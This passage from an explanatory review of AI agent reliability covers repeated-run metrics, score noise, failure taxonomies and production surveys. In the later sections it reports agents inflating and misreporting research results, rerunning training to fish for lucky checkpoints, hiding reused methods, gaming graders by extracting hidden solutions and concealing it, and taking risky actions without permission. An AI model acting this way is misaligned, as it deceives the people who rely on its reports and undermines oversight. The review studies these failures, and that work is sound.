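| Business workflows, August | GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% |
| Desktop computer, September | GPT-6 Astra, low effort | 5 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Audits, September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 87% | 44% |
| Audits, September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 | 66% | 82% | 31% |
| Audits, September | GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 44% | 76% | 13% |
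| Audits, September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 44% | 64% | 18% |
| Game logic, September | Qwen 3.8 Max | 3 | 45.4% | 62.5% | 27.8% |
| Game engine, October | Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 65.5% | 80.4% | 48.8% |

A selector can raise a model's score by at most the difference between its pass@1 and pass@k. For GPT-6 Astra, that difference was less than a point on the desktop tasks and 32 points on the audits, so how much selection can help depends on the tasks as well as the model. Astra solved 42 of the 50 desktop tasks in all five runs and six in none.

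GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same success rate on the audits. With eight runs and a perfect selector, Astra would solve 76% of the audits and Sol 64%, but Sol had slightly more audits that it solved on every run. On the business workflows, Kimi-K3 had the highest coverage of all the models, solving 93.9% at least once in 20 runs, but it solved only 17.6% in all 20 runs (pass^20). A company could benefit from that coverage only if it could run each workflow 20 times, recognise a good run and undo the others.

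*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) found a similar trade-off on engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases. Over five runs, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and every time on 9, compared with 36 and 15 for GPT-6 Astra. Opus is the better fit for someone who can check several attempts, and Astra for someone who needs a single attempt to be right.

The scaffold can also affect consistency. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), moving GPT-5.6 Sol from a simple scaffold to OpenHands raised its pass^3 from 64.1% to 72.4%, but its pass@3 only from 85.3% to 88.2%. The test had 17 tasks, so the difference may not hold elsewhere.

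Plain prompted models also vary from one reply to the next, though extra reasoning seems to reduce this variation. On *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which tests models rather than agents, GPT-6.2 Astra at low reasoning effort had a pass@1 of 94.9% and a pass^4 of 90.7%. At very high effort, the figures were 97.8% and 97.5%.

### A score for consistency

The broadest study of agent reliability is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). They used the 165 validation questions of GAIA and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

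Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The researchers then repeated the tasks under altered conditions. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt in five ways, with typos and abbreviations. One program made tool calls fail, and another changed the format of the data, for example by renaming fields or writing dates differently.

To measure outcome consistency, the study takes the share p of successful runs for each of T tasks and computes

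C = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)².

A task's consistency score is 1 if its five runs all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. Suppose an agent succeeds in all five runs on six tasks, in four runs on two tasks, in two runs on one task and in none on the last. Its pass@1 is 80%, and its consistency is (6 + 0.72 + 0.04 + 1)/10, or about 0.78.

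An earlier version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave a score of zero to every task whose runs didn't all have the same result. The project's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, explains the correction.

With five runs, chance agreement raises the new formula's score. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task should get 0.36 but will average 0.49, and one with a 50% chance will average 0.20 instead of zero. Reliable failure also scores as highly as reliable success. On Princeton's leaderboard, the agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14. The agent with the lowest consistency, 0.55, has an accuracy of 50.3%.

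Consistency can fall as a model improves, which complicates comparisons over time. For example, if a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.

### Two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases while reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to altered conditions, and how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. Part of the slow rise is probably due to including robustness in the average, since most models already did well on it and had little room to improve. Overall scores on the leaderboard range from 0.69 to 0.87, so the best agent is less than half as far from a perfect score as the worst.

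Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They took similar kinds of action in each run but in different orders, a pattern the researchers call "what but not when". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. The number of tokens and tool calls also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA.

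*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), by contrast, found in 1,140 runs of six models that agents varied mainly in the arguments they passed to tools, rather than in the choice or order of tools. Failure was associated with differences in the choice and order of tools, but not with differences in arguments. The two studies may disagree because they used different tasks. Open-ended web browsing probably allows more sequences of actions than a fixed set of tool calls.

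**Robustness.** Most agents coped well with failed tool calls and changed data formats, but rewording the prompt, including adding typos, lowered the accuracy of several models, particularly on GAIA. The tool failures were a mild test, which may explain why they did less harm. The program injected a fault into 20% of calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries. Only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of the faults would have reached the agent, which is about 2% of all calls.

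**Confidence.** After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Newer models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But they were not reliably better at telling their successes from their failures. The measure of this is how often a successful task gets a higher confidence rating than a failed one, and guessing would score 0.5. The highest score was 0.75, while the most accurate agent on the leaderboard scored 0.54.

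On τ-bench, most agents' reported confidence was no better than chance at identifying the tasks they had solved. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. This suggests that selecting the run in which an agent reports the most confidence may not work well, although the study compared confidence across tasks, not among runs of the same task.

GPT-4o checked the transcripts for broken rules. In the airline tasks, violations included changing a booking without permission, skipping an identity check and refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. The paper describes most violations as low or moderate in severity. On the leaderboard, however, ten of the 15 agents average at least 0.5 for severity across tasks with a violation, where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. The researchers kept safety out of the overall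 score because an average could hide rare but disastrous failures.

Some of the inconsistency on τ-bench may come from the simulated customer rather than the agent. If the customer words a request differently in each run, the agent faces a slightly different task.

When the researchers examined their GAIA scaffold, they found many cases of agents going straight to websites that host the benchmark's answers. They blocked these sites and closed two other leaks for the final version of the paper.

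Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover few of the tasks agents do, that another scaffold might give different results, and that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. A language-model judge may also misjudge violations. They add that running agents at temperature zero may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

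Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models will make separate measurements of reliability redundant only if they succeed every time. Current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder ones. Until then, two agents with equal accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its developers can study those failures and its users can avoid those tasks, which is much harder if the failures change from run to run.

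The audit results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol support this reply, but the objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. If runs are independent, pass^5 must lie between the fifth power of pass@1 and pass@1. At 60% accuracy, pass^5 can be anywhere from 8% to 60%, so accuracy is a poor guide to reliability. The range narrows to 77–95% at 95% accuracy and 95–99% at 99% accuracy. These bounds apply only to consistency, and an agent with 99% accuracy could still delete a database in the other 1% of runs.

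Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone using an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time, and selecting among candidates only helps when they differ. The researchers accept this and suggest leaving out measures that conflict with an agent's purpose.

### Longer tasks

GAIA and τ-bench contain mostly short tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) studied how reliability changes with task length, using 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The shortest tasks would take a person up to five minutes and the longest at least two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs.

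The study also gives partial credit to distinguish agents that fail after doing most of a task from those that barely start it. For example, an agent fixing a slow database query gets 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduces the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests.

| Kind of task | Average score, shortest tasks | Average score, longest tasks |
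|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The web-research figures come from Seven Mental's *Reliability Decay(可靠性衰减)*, a summary of the study's data. It attributes the steep fall in software engineering to the way each change to a program depends on earlier ones. In document processing, length made almost no difference. These are average scores, so a decline means that agents completed less of the work, not necessarily that results varied more between runs.

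Khanal and colleagues argue that reliability falls faster than linearly as tasks become longer and more complex. According to tianpan.co's *The Long-Horizon Evaluation Gap* (2026), pass@1 fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest, which it calls worse than independent errors would predict. But if agents had a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, success would fall from 76.3% to about 0.15% on a task 24 times as long, a far steeper decline than the one observed. Independent errors would produce the observed decline if the longest tasks had only 2.4 times as many steps where the agent could fail as the shortest. Khanal and colleagues note that human time can be a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs.

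The study also measures how much more success rates vary among long tasks than among short ones. The variance at least doubled for the strongest models but rose by at most 26% for the middling ones. The paper treats this as a sign of capability, not instability, which seems right. Even if an agent always got the same result on a given task, solving 90% of short tasks and half of long ones would raise its variance among tasks from 0.09 to 0.25, a factor of 2.8.

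For all ten models, adding a memory of earlier steps to the agent scaffold either lowered the partial-credit score on long tasks or left it unchanged.

### How noisy is a single score?

Most papers run an agent once per task and report the share of tasks it solved. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested how reliable such scores are. They combined three open models, two scaffolds and two temperatures, and ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs.

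The gap between the best and worst of a configuration's ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation was typically 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, the scores of two equally good agents, each run once per task, would differ by more than 4 points about one time in 20.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make the agents deterministic, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change which token is most likely. It also changed how well some agents worked. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero in the same scaffold, with the same run-to-run variation. Rabanser and colleagues' use of temperature zero may therefore affect accuracy as well as consistency.

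Bjarnason and colleagues trace the variation to very early differences. In two runs at temperature zero, a model wrote the same 93 tokens about a task in Django, a web framework, then planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole folder and solved the task.

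The noise in a score is directly related to outcome consistency. A task with success probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of tasks solved, and (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). For N tasks with independent results, the standard deviation of a single-run score is therefore

√((1 − C) / 4N),

where C is the agent's true outcome consistency. With 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies a consistency of 0.55. Tasks that an agent always solves or always fails add no noise at all.

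*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) shows the same effect with a small coding agent. Over eight runs, the agent never solved 83 of 128 tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35. The standard deviation of its score was 1.0 points, whereas it would have been 1.75 if every task had been equally difficult.

An agent's total score can stay the same across runs while its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in each of two runs on 278 computer-use tasks, but 17.3% of the tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse. Noise can also change rankings. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) estimated that single-run scores would put its four models in a different order 29.3% of the time.

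Researchers can reduce the noise with more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

n = 15.7 × (σ/d)²

complete runs of the benchmark for each agent, where σ is the standard deviation of a single-run score. With σ = 1.5, this means two runs for a difference of 5 points, 9 for 2 points and 36 for 1 point. Confirming a gain of 1.5 points, like the one Zou and colleagues got on this benchmark by adding a small selector to MiniMax, would take 16 runs with the selector and 16 without.

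### The same mistake on every run

Two runs can diverge within a few tokens and still end in the same wrong answer. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using the same minimal scaffold. The last column counts tasks on which the agent submitted a patch in all five runs and every patch failed.

| Model | Runs with a submitted patch | Runs that solved the task | Tasks with five wrong patches |
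|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

In one task, Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, was silently converting some data. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, a change of four lines. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning that this behavior would change in future. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way and also failed all five times.

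GPT-5's failed patches for the same task had a text overlap of 0.27, which seems too low to fit Mehta's description of the wrong patches for a task as nearly identical. Patches from different tasks had an overlap of 0.01, but this comparison shows little, because patches for the same bug should resemble each other more than patches for unrelated ones. A more informative result is that repeated failures resembled each other more than the failed patches did on tasks where the agent did not submit every time. The agents seem to have repeated an interpretation of the task rather than the exact code.

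The paper also states that for almost every task, either all five runs succeeded or none did. This overstates the pattern for GPT-5, which failed 139 of its 250 runs. The 19 tasks it never solved account for 95 of those failures. The other 44 came from tasks it solved at least once, with at most four failures each, so at least 11 of the 50 tasks had mixed results.

Choosing among GPT-5's runs can help only on those mixed tasks. A perfect selector would raise its success rate from 44% to 58% with three runs and to 62% with five. The other 38% of tasks had no correct patch among the five. If every task had the same 44% chance of success, a perfect selector would reach 82% with three runs.

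Agreement between runs is also misleading when they repeatedly fail by misreading the task in the same way. A vote that groups patches by approach would favour the shared misreading, and a judge that treats agreement as evidence would assign it higher confidence. A selector for these tasks has to be able to reject every candidate, or the user pays for five patches and still gets a wrong one. Most best-of-n systems never reject every candidate.

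Mehta tried to prevent the misreadings with prompts. Asking the agent to state its understanding of the bug before editing changed Claude's success rate from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. Asking GPT-5 to write a failing test first gave a success rate of 44.0%. An agent that has misread a task will probably write a test for the wrong behaviour.

Candidates from different models may be more useful. On 16 of the tasks where a model produced five wrong patches, only one of the four models did so, and the others either solved the task or failed less consistently. But on seven, at least three models produced five wrong patches, and eight of the 50 tasks went unsolved by every model in every run. More samples from these models would probably not help much on those tasks, but a clearer task description might.

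Sometimes the right candidate is no change. Mehta applied the correct fix to ten tasks before giving the agents the original bug reports. All four models edited the already correct code in at least 60% of runs. GPT-5 left it unchanged most often, in 40% of runs.

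## How agents fail, from readings of their transcripts

Repeated runs show how often an agent fails and whether it fails the same tasks each time. To find out what went wrong, someone has to read the transcripts, which contain every message, tool call and result. A reader can often see where an agent ignores an error message or edits the wrong file, but a long run contains many odd-looking actions, most of them harmless.

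### How researchers label a run

One way to classify failures is to read transcripts before choosing the categories. For *AgentRx* (2026), three annotators independently read runs from three domains step by step and wrote a memo whenever something went wrong, even if the agent later repaired it. They compared their memos and stopped adding categories when new runs showed no new kinds of failure. Then they froze the definitions and used them to label the remaining runs. Their nine categories, which *AgentAtlas* (2026) adopts, include misreading the goal, choosing the wrong tool, using the right tool on the wrong target and failing to recover from an earlier mistake.

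People can't read many runs this carefully, so larger studies use a language-model judge. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 label 13 kinds of agent failure in about 152,000 pieces of real work by the coding agent OpenHands. Each piece runs from a user's request until the agent declares that it has finished. The researchers asked language models for patterns that separated good runs from bad ones, and experts then merged, split and reworded the suggestions to produce the list of failures. The judge had to cite evidence for every label and omit the label when in doubt.

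*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* uses the same 13 failures and adds 15 more. The researchers hid the test results from the judge, because seeing that a run failed may bias the judge toward finding faults. They also ran the judge twice on each transcript and averaged the answers. Runs that passed the tests got fewer labels, as one would hope.

This suggests the labels measure something real, but any single label may still be wrong. Wang and colleagues trained a small model that predicted o3's labels fairly well, especially for looping. That shows only that o3 was consistent, since a judge that always made the same mistake would be just as predictable. To measure how often o3 was right, people would have to label the same runs.

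### How common each failure is

The rates that Wang and colleagues publish seem to combine 1,547 pieces of real work with 2,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, because their counts fit only a total of about 3,550. The table uses other counts in the paper to separate the two, so its percentages are approximate. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher or lower the success rate was when a failure was present. Success means that the agent's code passed the tests on SWE-bench, or that developers accepted it in real use. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

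| Failure | Real work | SWE-bench | Success, real work | Success, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored an instruction | 32% | 47% | −1 | −4 |
| Insufficient testing | 32% | 21% | −1 | −21* |
| Incomplete implementation | 17% | 12% | +1 | −21* |
| Insufficient debugging | 14% | 14% | +2 | −18* |
| Added unrequested features | 13% | 29% | +4* | −2 |
| Misunderstood the goal | 10% | 6% | −5* | −25* |
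| Risky action without permission | 10% | 1% | +5* | +19 |
| File management errors | 7% | 35% | +6* | −2 |
| Looping | 5% | 2% | +6* | −20* |

On SWE-bench, an agent that tested too little or left work unfinished was much more likely to fail. In real use, most of these differences disappeared or reversed, and developers were slightly more likely to accept code from an agent that had looped. Looping surely doesn't improve code, but perhaps agents loop more on long, important work, which developers are also more eager to finish and keep.

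Researchers who study systems of several agents often use MAST, a list of 14 types of failure by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), about 42% of the failures in MAST's transcripts came from flaws in the system's specification, such as an ambiguous prompt or a badly defined role. Another 37% came from agents working at cross purposes, and 21% from missing or faulty checks. These percentages come from just over 200 transcripts from seven frameworks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a MAST dataset of more than 1,600 transcripts, probably a later version.

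*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to its own agent and found similar proportions. About 32% of the labels were for working at cross purposes, and 24% were for stopping early or for missing or faulty checks. The two most common failures it lists are repeating a step (16%) and acting against the agent's own stated reasoning (13%).

The agreement may be a coincidence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that such a breakdown reflects the tasks, tools and permissions of one study and isn't a base rate for agents in general. For example, the same judge found the file management errors in the table above five times as often on SWE-bench as in real work.

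### Which mistake caused the failure?

The annotators for *AgentRx* also marked a "critical failure step" in each failed run, meaning the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. This is more useful than a list of everything that went wrong, but it requires annotators to judge cause. Suppose an agent repairs the shop's invoice script by editing `total()` without opening the helper function, then stops without testing the amount "3,50". Readers might disagree about whether the decisive mistake was the edit or the missing test.

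Readers could settle this by measuring how much each suspected action changed the chance of success (its advantage), but only where they can restore the state before that action. Some failures also happen only when more than one mistake is made, which is why *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run.

Comparing failed runs with successful ones can also mislead. Failed runs tend to be longer, but hard tasks make runs both longer and more likely to fail. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's study of 9,374 runs, in which longer runs were more likely to succeed once the difficulty of the task was taken into account. Among equally hard tasks, an agent that works longer may be gathering more information and checking more.

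Benchmarks sometimes record a failure when the agent hasn't failed. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examines a general-purpose agent that scored 13 points below a specialised one on customer-service tasks. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't start the grader, so the benchmark graded only about half of its runs and recorded the rest as failures. Grading those runs by the benchmark's own rule closed the gap, so anyone reading them for mistakes would have been explaining failures that never happened. Liu also found transcripts that listed the grader's actions as the agent's.

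Reading only the transcripts of failed runs leaves out runs that succeeded by luck or by unsafe means. For example, an agent may delete a file without permission and still pass every test.

### Failures that a plain prompted model can also have

Both plain prompted models and agents can misread a question or state something false, but an agent can then build on the mistake for 50 turns. In the table above, misunderstanding the goal was uncommon but had the largest negative effect on both kinds of work.

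Mehta's repeated runs of GPT-5 showed that a selector can correct a misreading only if the candidates interpret the task differently. A selector that uses the same model as the generator may misread the task in the same way. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, selecting each action from several candidates changed the share of runs with a misunderstood goal by no more than four percentage points for either generator.

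When a request is unclear, an agent should often ask a question. Wang and colleagues' judge found that the agent should have asked one in about 10% of real work, but in only one of the 2,000 SWE-bench runs. SWE-bench has no user to answer, so it can't test whether an agent asks when it should. A selector that gives high scores to visible progress might also choose a response that guesses over one that asks.

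An agent's false statements about its own work are easier to check, at least in principle, than its false statements about the world, because the transcript shows whether the tests ran. To check statements about the world, a selector needs a reliable source to compare them with, and this is as hard for an agent's answer as for a chatbot's.

### Failures that need a loop

The remaining common failures can occur only when a model acts repeatedly and changes things. The table shows when a selector could catch each one.

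| Failure | What a reader sees | When a selector can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Looping | The agent repeats a failed action | Before the repeat, if another candidate is different |
| Lost context | The agent breaks a rule it followed earlier | Before the action, if the selector still has the rule |
| Damaged state | The agent overwrites or deletes something it needs | Before the action, or afterwards if the run used a copy |
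| Misused tool | A malformed command, or a correct one on the wrong file | Before the action, if the selector can tell what the right target is |
| Stopping early | The agent submits with time and budget left | When it proposes to submit |
| Unchecked work | The agent submits without a relevant test | When it proposes to submit, or by testing the finished run |

Looping is the easiest failure to catch because the history contains the repeated command, while lost context is harder to catch. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 two research projects of six days each, with rules about the length of the paper and the time to spend exploring ideas. The agents acknowledged the rules at first but later broke them. The researchers think the instructions faded as the scaffold compacted the history. A selector that reads the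 same compacted history would lack them too, so the scaffold should give it the original instructions separately. A short program would be enough to check a page limit.

The same two agents stopped early despite having tools to check their remaining time and money. Both used less than half of their $3,000 budget for model use, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration and settled on a method after five. When the researchers repeated the other project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the agent instead used up its budget in just over two days, before it had properly tested its best idea.

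Neither of the Opus agents abandoned its approach and started again, even after repeated rejections. A selector that picks single actions probably couldn't have helped, because it can't choose to start again if no candidate proposes it. Running the whole task several times might have explored different ideas, but each run would have taken another six days.

Unchecked work is more complicated than an agent forgetting to run tests. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, the judge found related faults in many of the hard runs without a selector:

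| Fault | K2-Horizon | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Left some requirements untested | 21% | 68% |
| Ignored a check that contradicted its conclusion | 18% | 46% |
| Checked the format of the output but not the values | 14% | 36% |
| Did not check the final files | 10% | 26% |

A selector that checks only whether the tests passed would miss most of these failures. *FeatureArc* (2026) therefore labels the strongest check an agent ran, from relevant tests down to no check. It also distinguishes agents that stopped without checking from agents that saw a failure and dismissed it. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which agents find the information they need but don't use it to make the right change.

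Failure labels like these can improve a selector. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to choose among eight complete runs for each of 148 SWE-bench issues. Random choice solved 57.9% of the issues. A selector trained only on which code people had kept solved 63.6%, and one that also learned to predict the failure labels solved 73.8%. A selector trained without data from real use solved 45.6%, which was worse than random choice. Training a selector to predict what went wrong in a run, as well as whether it succeeded, may therefore improve its choices. The gains look larger than they would across all issues, because the researchers included only issues with both successful and failed runs, where selection can make a difference.

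### When the agent's report is too favourable

An agent that fails usually still writes a report, and a person or a selector may have little else to judge its work by. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which the reports were seriously misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method that beat a strong baseline. Epoch compared the results with SDPO, a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

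On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the part of the method that followed the task's rules achieved only 15% of the gain at equal training time. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance, although Fable 5 claimed in its write-up that it did.

Both agents had repeated almost identical training runs, so a useless method could look better by chance. If the scores of such runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will typically be about 1.5 points above the average, which is another case of the winner's curse.

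Owen and Bye say the transcripts show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented existing ideas as new. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, but they don't settle how much of it was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

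Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, had similar problems. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It had searched the code for "SDPO" but never mentioned SDPO as the basis of its method.

Kirgis and colleagues studied agents' attempts at the research questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the attempts and firmly rejected both, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the logs and code that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. The agents started with exciting claims and gave them up in favour of negative results. GPT-5.6 Sol also reported a negative result in the repeat experiment, although it had inflated its results in Epoch's test.

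The difference may come from the tasks. Epoch asked for a higher score, which an agent can get by luck. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a convincing paper and had AI reviewers criticise the drafts. Kirgis and colleagues also defined reward hacking narrowly, and some of their collaborators thought settling so early for a negative result came close to reward hacking. Each study ran Sol only once, so chance could also explain the difference.

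Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs, according to their summary, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They still disagreed among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on an early idea. They also acknowledge that they may have noticed the failures they expected more readily than others.

The agents' own reviews were still somewhat generous. In 15 rounds of revision, a reviewer that saw only the finished paper never accepted it, but it mostly gave "Weak Reject" to work that the experts rated "Reject" or "Strong Reject". Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of their outside AI reviewers and cited its approval in their final reports. Choosing the most lenient of several reviewers inflates a score, just as choosing the best of several runs does. Because both papers were bad, the study doesn't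 show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

Checking the work itself was more effective. Five times, a subagent invented or misrepresented a result, and each time the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught it. This count excludes any false results that both the lead agent and the people reading the logs missed.

Other evidence suggests that unreliable reporting is common in AI-written research. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that scientists found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers in a new benchmark, *Into the Unknown*. The benchmark's paper (2026) cites an earlier study in which about 80% of coding-agent tasks had fabricated or invalid results. But agents sometimes correct themselves. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a laboratory where 20 of 62 agents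 publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

How much an overstated result misleads a selector depends on the evidence the selector uses. In Epoch's test, a selector that read only Fable 5's write-up would have seen a reported improvement. One that read the transcript could have found the remark about fishing, and one that repeated the training several times could have found that the method didn't help. Kim and colleagues' tournament compared the model's summaries of its own runs, so an overstatement in a summary could have influenced the choice.

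A selector that reads only the final messages will also reject accurate reports of failure in favor of false claims of success. If one of five runs solves a task, two end with accurate reports of failure and two with false claims of success, the selector has a one-in-three chance of picking the correct run. If no run solves the task, it will pick a false claim whenever there is one.

### Gaming the grader

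An agent may also pass the tests without doing the task. A plain prompted model can write a program that fits only the examples it has been given, but an agent with access to the test environment has more ways to cheat. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks. The Decoder reports that the model exploited bugs in the environment, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide what it had done. METR found that the model cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested. OpenAI acknowledges, in documentation quoted by R&D World, that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

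The cheating made the model's time horizon almost impossible to measure. METR (2026) calculated it in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in other settings.

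A selector that relies on the same tests the agent games will count cheating as success. Like other false acceptances, this does the most damage on hard tasks. If an agent solves a task honestly in 30% of runs and games the tests in 10%, a quarter of the passing runs are cheats. If it solves the task honestly in only 2% and still games the tests in 10%, five in six of the passing runs are cheats.

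Gaming may also be more common on hard tasks, since Epoch's agents began their reruns when they struggled to make progress. Measuring a test suite's false-acceptance rate only on honest mistakes will give a figure that is too low.

A selector that reads each action before the scaffold executes it could stop the agent from tampering with the tests, although a selector told to favour progress towards a passing score might choose the tampering. Tests that the agent can't read or change are a better defence, especially if the scaffold runs them on a fresh copy of the work. Such tests wouldn't have caught Epoch's agents, because their training runs were real, but repeating the training would have, since a lucky result seldom recurs over several new attempts.

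## Evidence from agents in use: surveys, paid work and incident reports

Every benchmark has some way to grade an agent's work, even if the agent can game it, but companies that use agents often have nothing comparable. If an agent prepares requests for insurance approval, for example, the company may learn of a mistake only when it loses money or a patient has to wait.

### What the builders of deployed agents report

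In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined 20 systems, including that insurance agent, through interviews. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in production or being piloted.

They conclude that reliability is the main difficulty. The survey supports this only indirectly, because the 38% of respondents who gave "core technical performance" as their top priority were choosing a category that also covers robustness and scalability. Another 17% chose compliance and 3% governance. The interviews give more specific evidence. Seven teams lacked adequate tests for their task and relied on experts to review the output. Five found that mistakes became more common as tasks grew more complex. Newer models could also break existing workflows, so some teams kept an old model running alongside its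 replacement.

Most teams respond by limiting what the agent does alone. Of the 60 deployed systems with data on this, 68% take ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. With so few steps, errors have little chance to compound, and the person has little to check. By comparison, K2-Horizon averaged 70 turns per task on Terminal-Bench without a selector.

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fix the order of the work in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and it does so in an isolated environment with automatic checks.

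Human review is the most common evaluation method, used by 74% of the 31 respondents who described their methods, while 52% use a language-model judge and 42% use fixed rules. All the interviewed teams that use a judge combine it with human review. The judge rates its confidence in each output, and experts review the low-confidence outputs and a random sample of the rest, because the judge's false acceptances would otherwise go unnoticed.

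These systems often have time to generate several candidates, since 66% of them can take minutes or longer to respond. Pan and colleagues suggest that this allows time for methods such as search and verification. But a company also needs a way to choose among the candidates. Coding agents have compilers and test suites for this, but most of the other agents in the interviews had no fast automatic check.

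Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through events and a course at Berkeley, a meetup and their own networks, so the sample is far from random. They studied systems that had reached users, which leaves out teams that tried agents and gave up. They warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, which are now several generations old, and teams may have loosened their step limits since.

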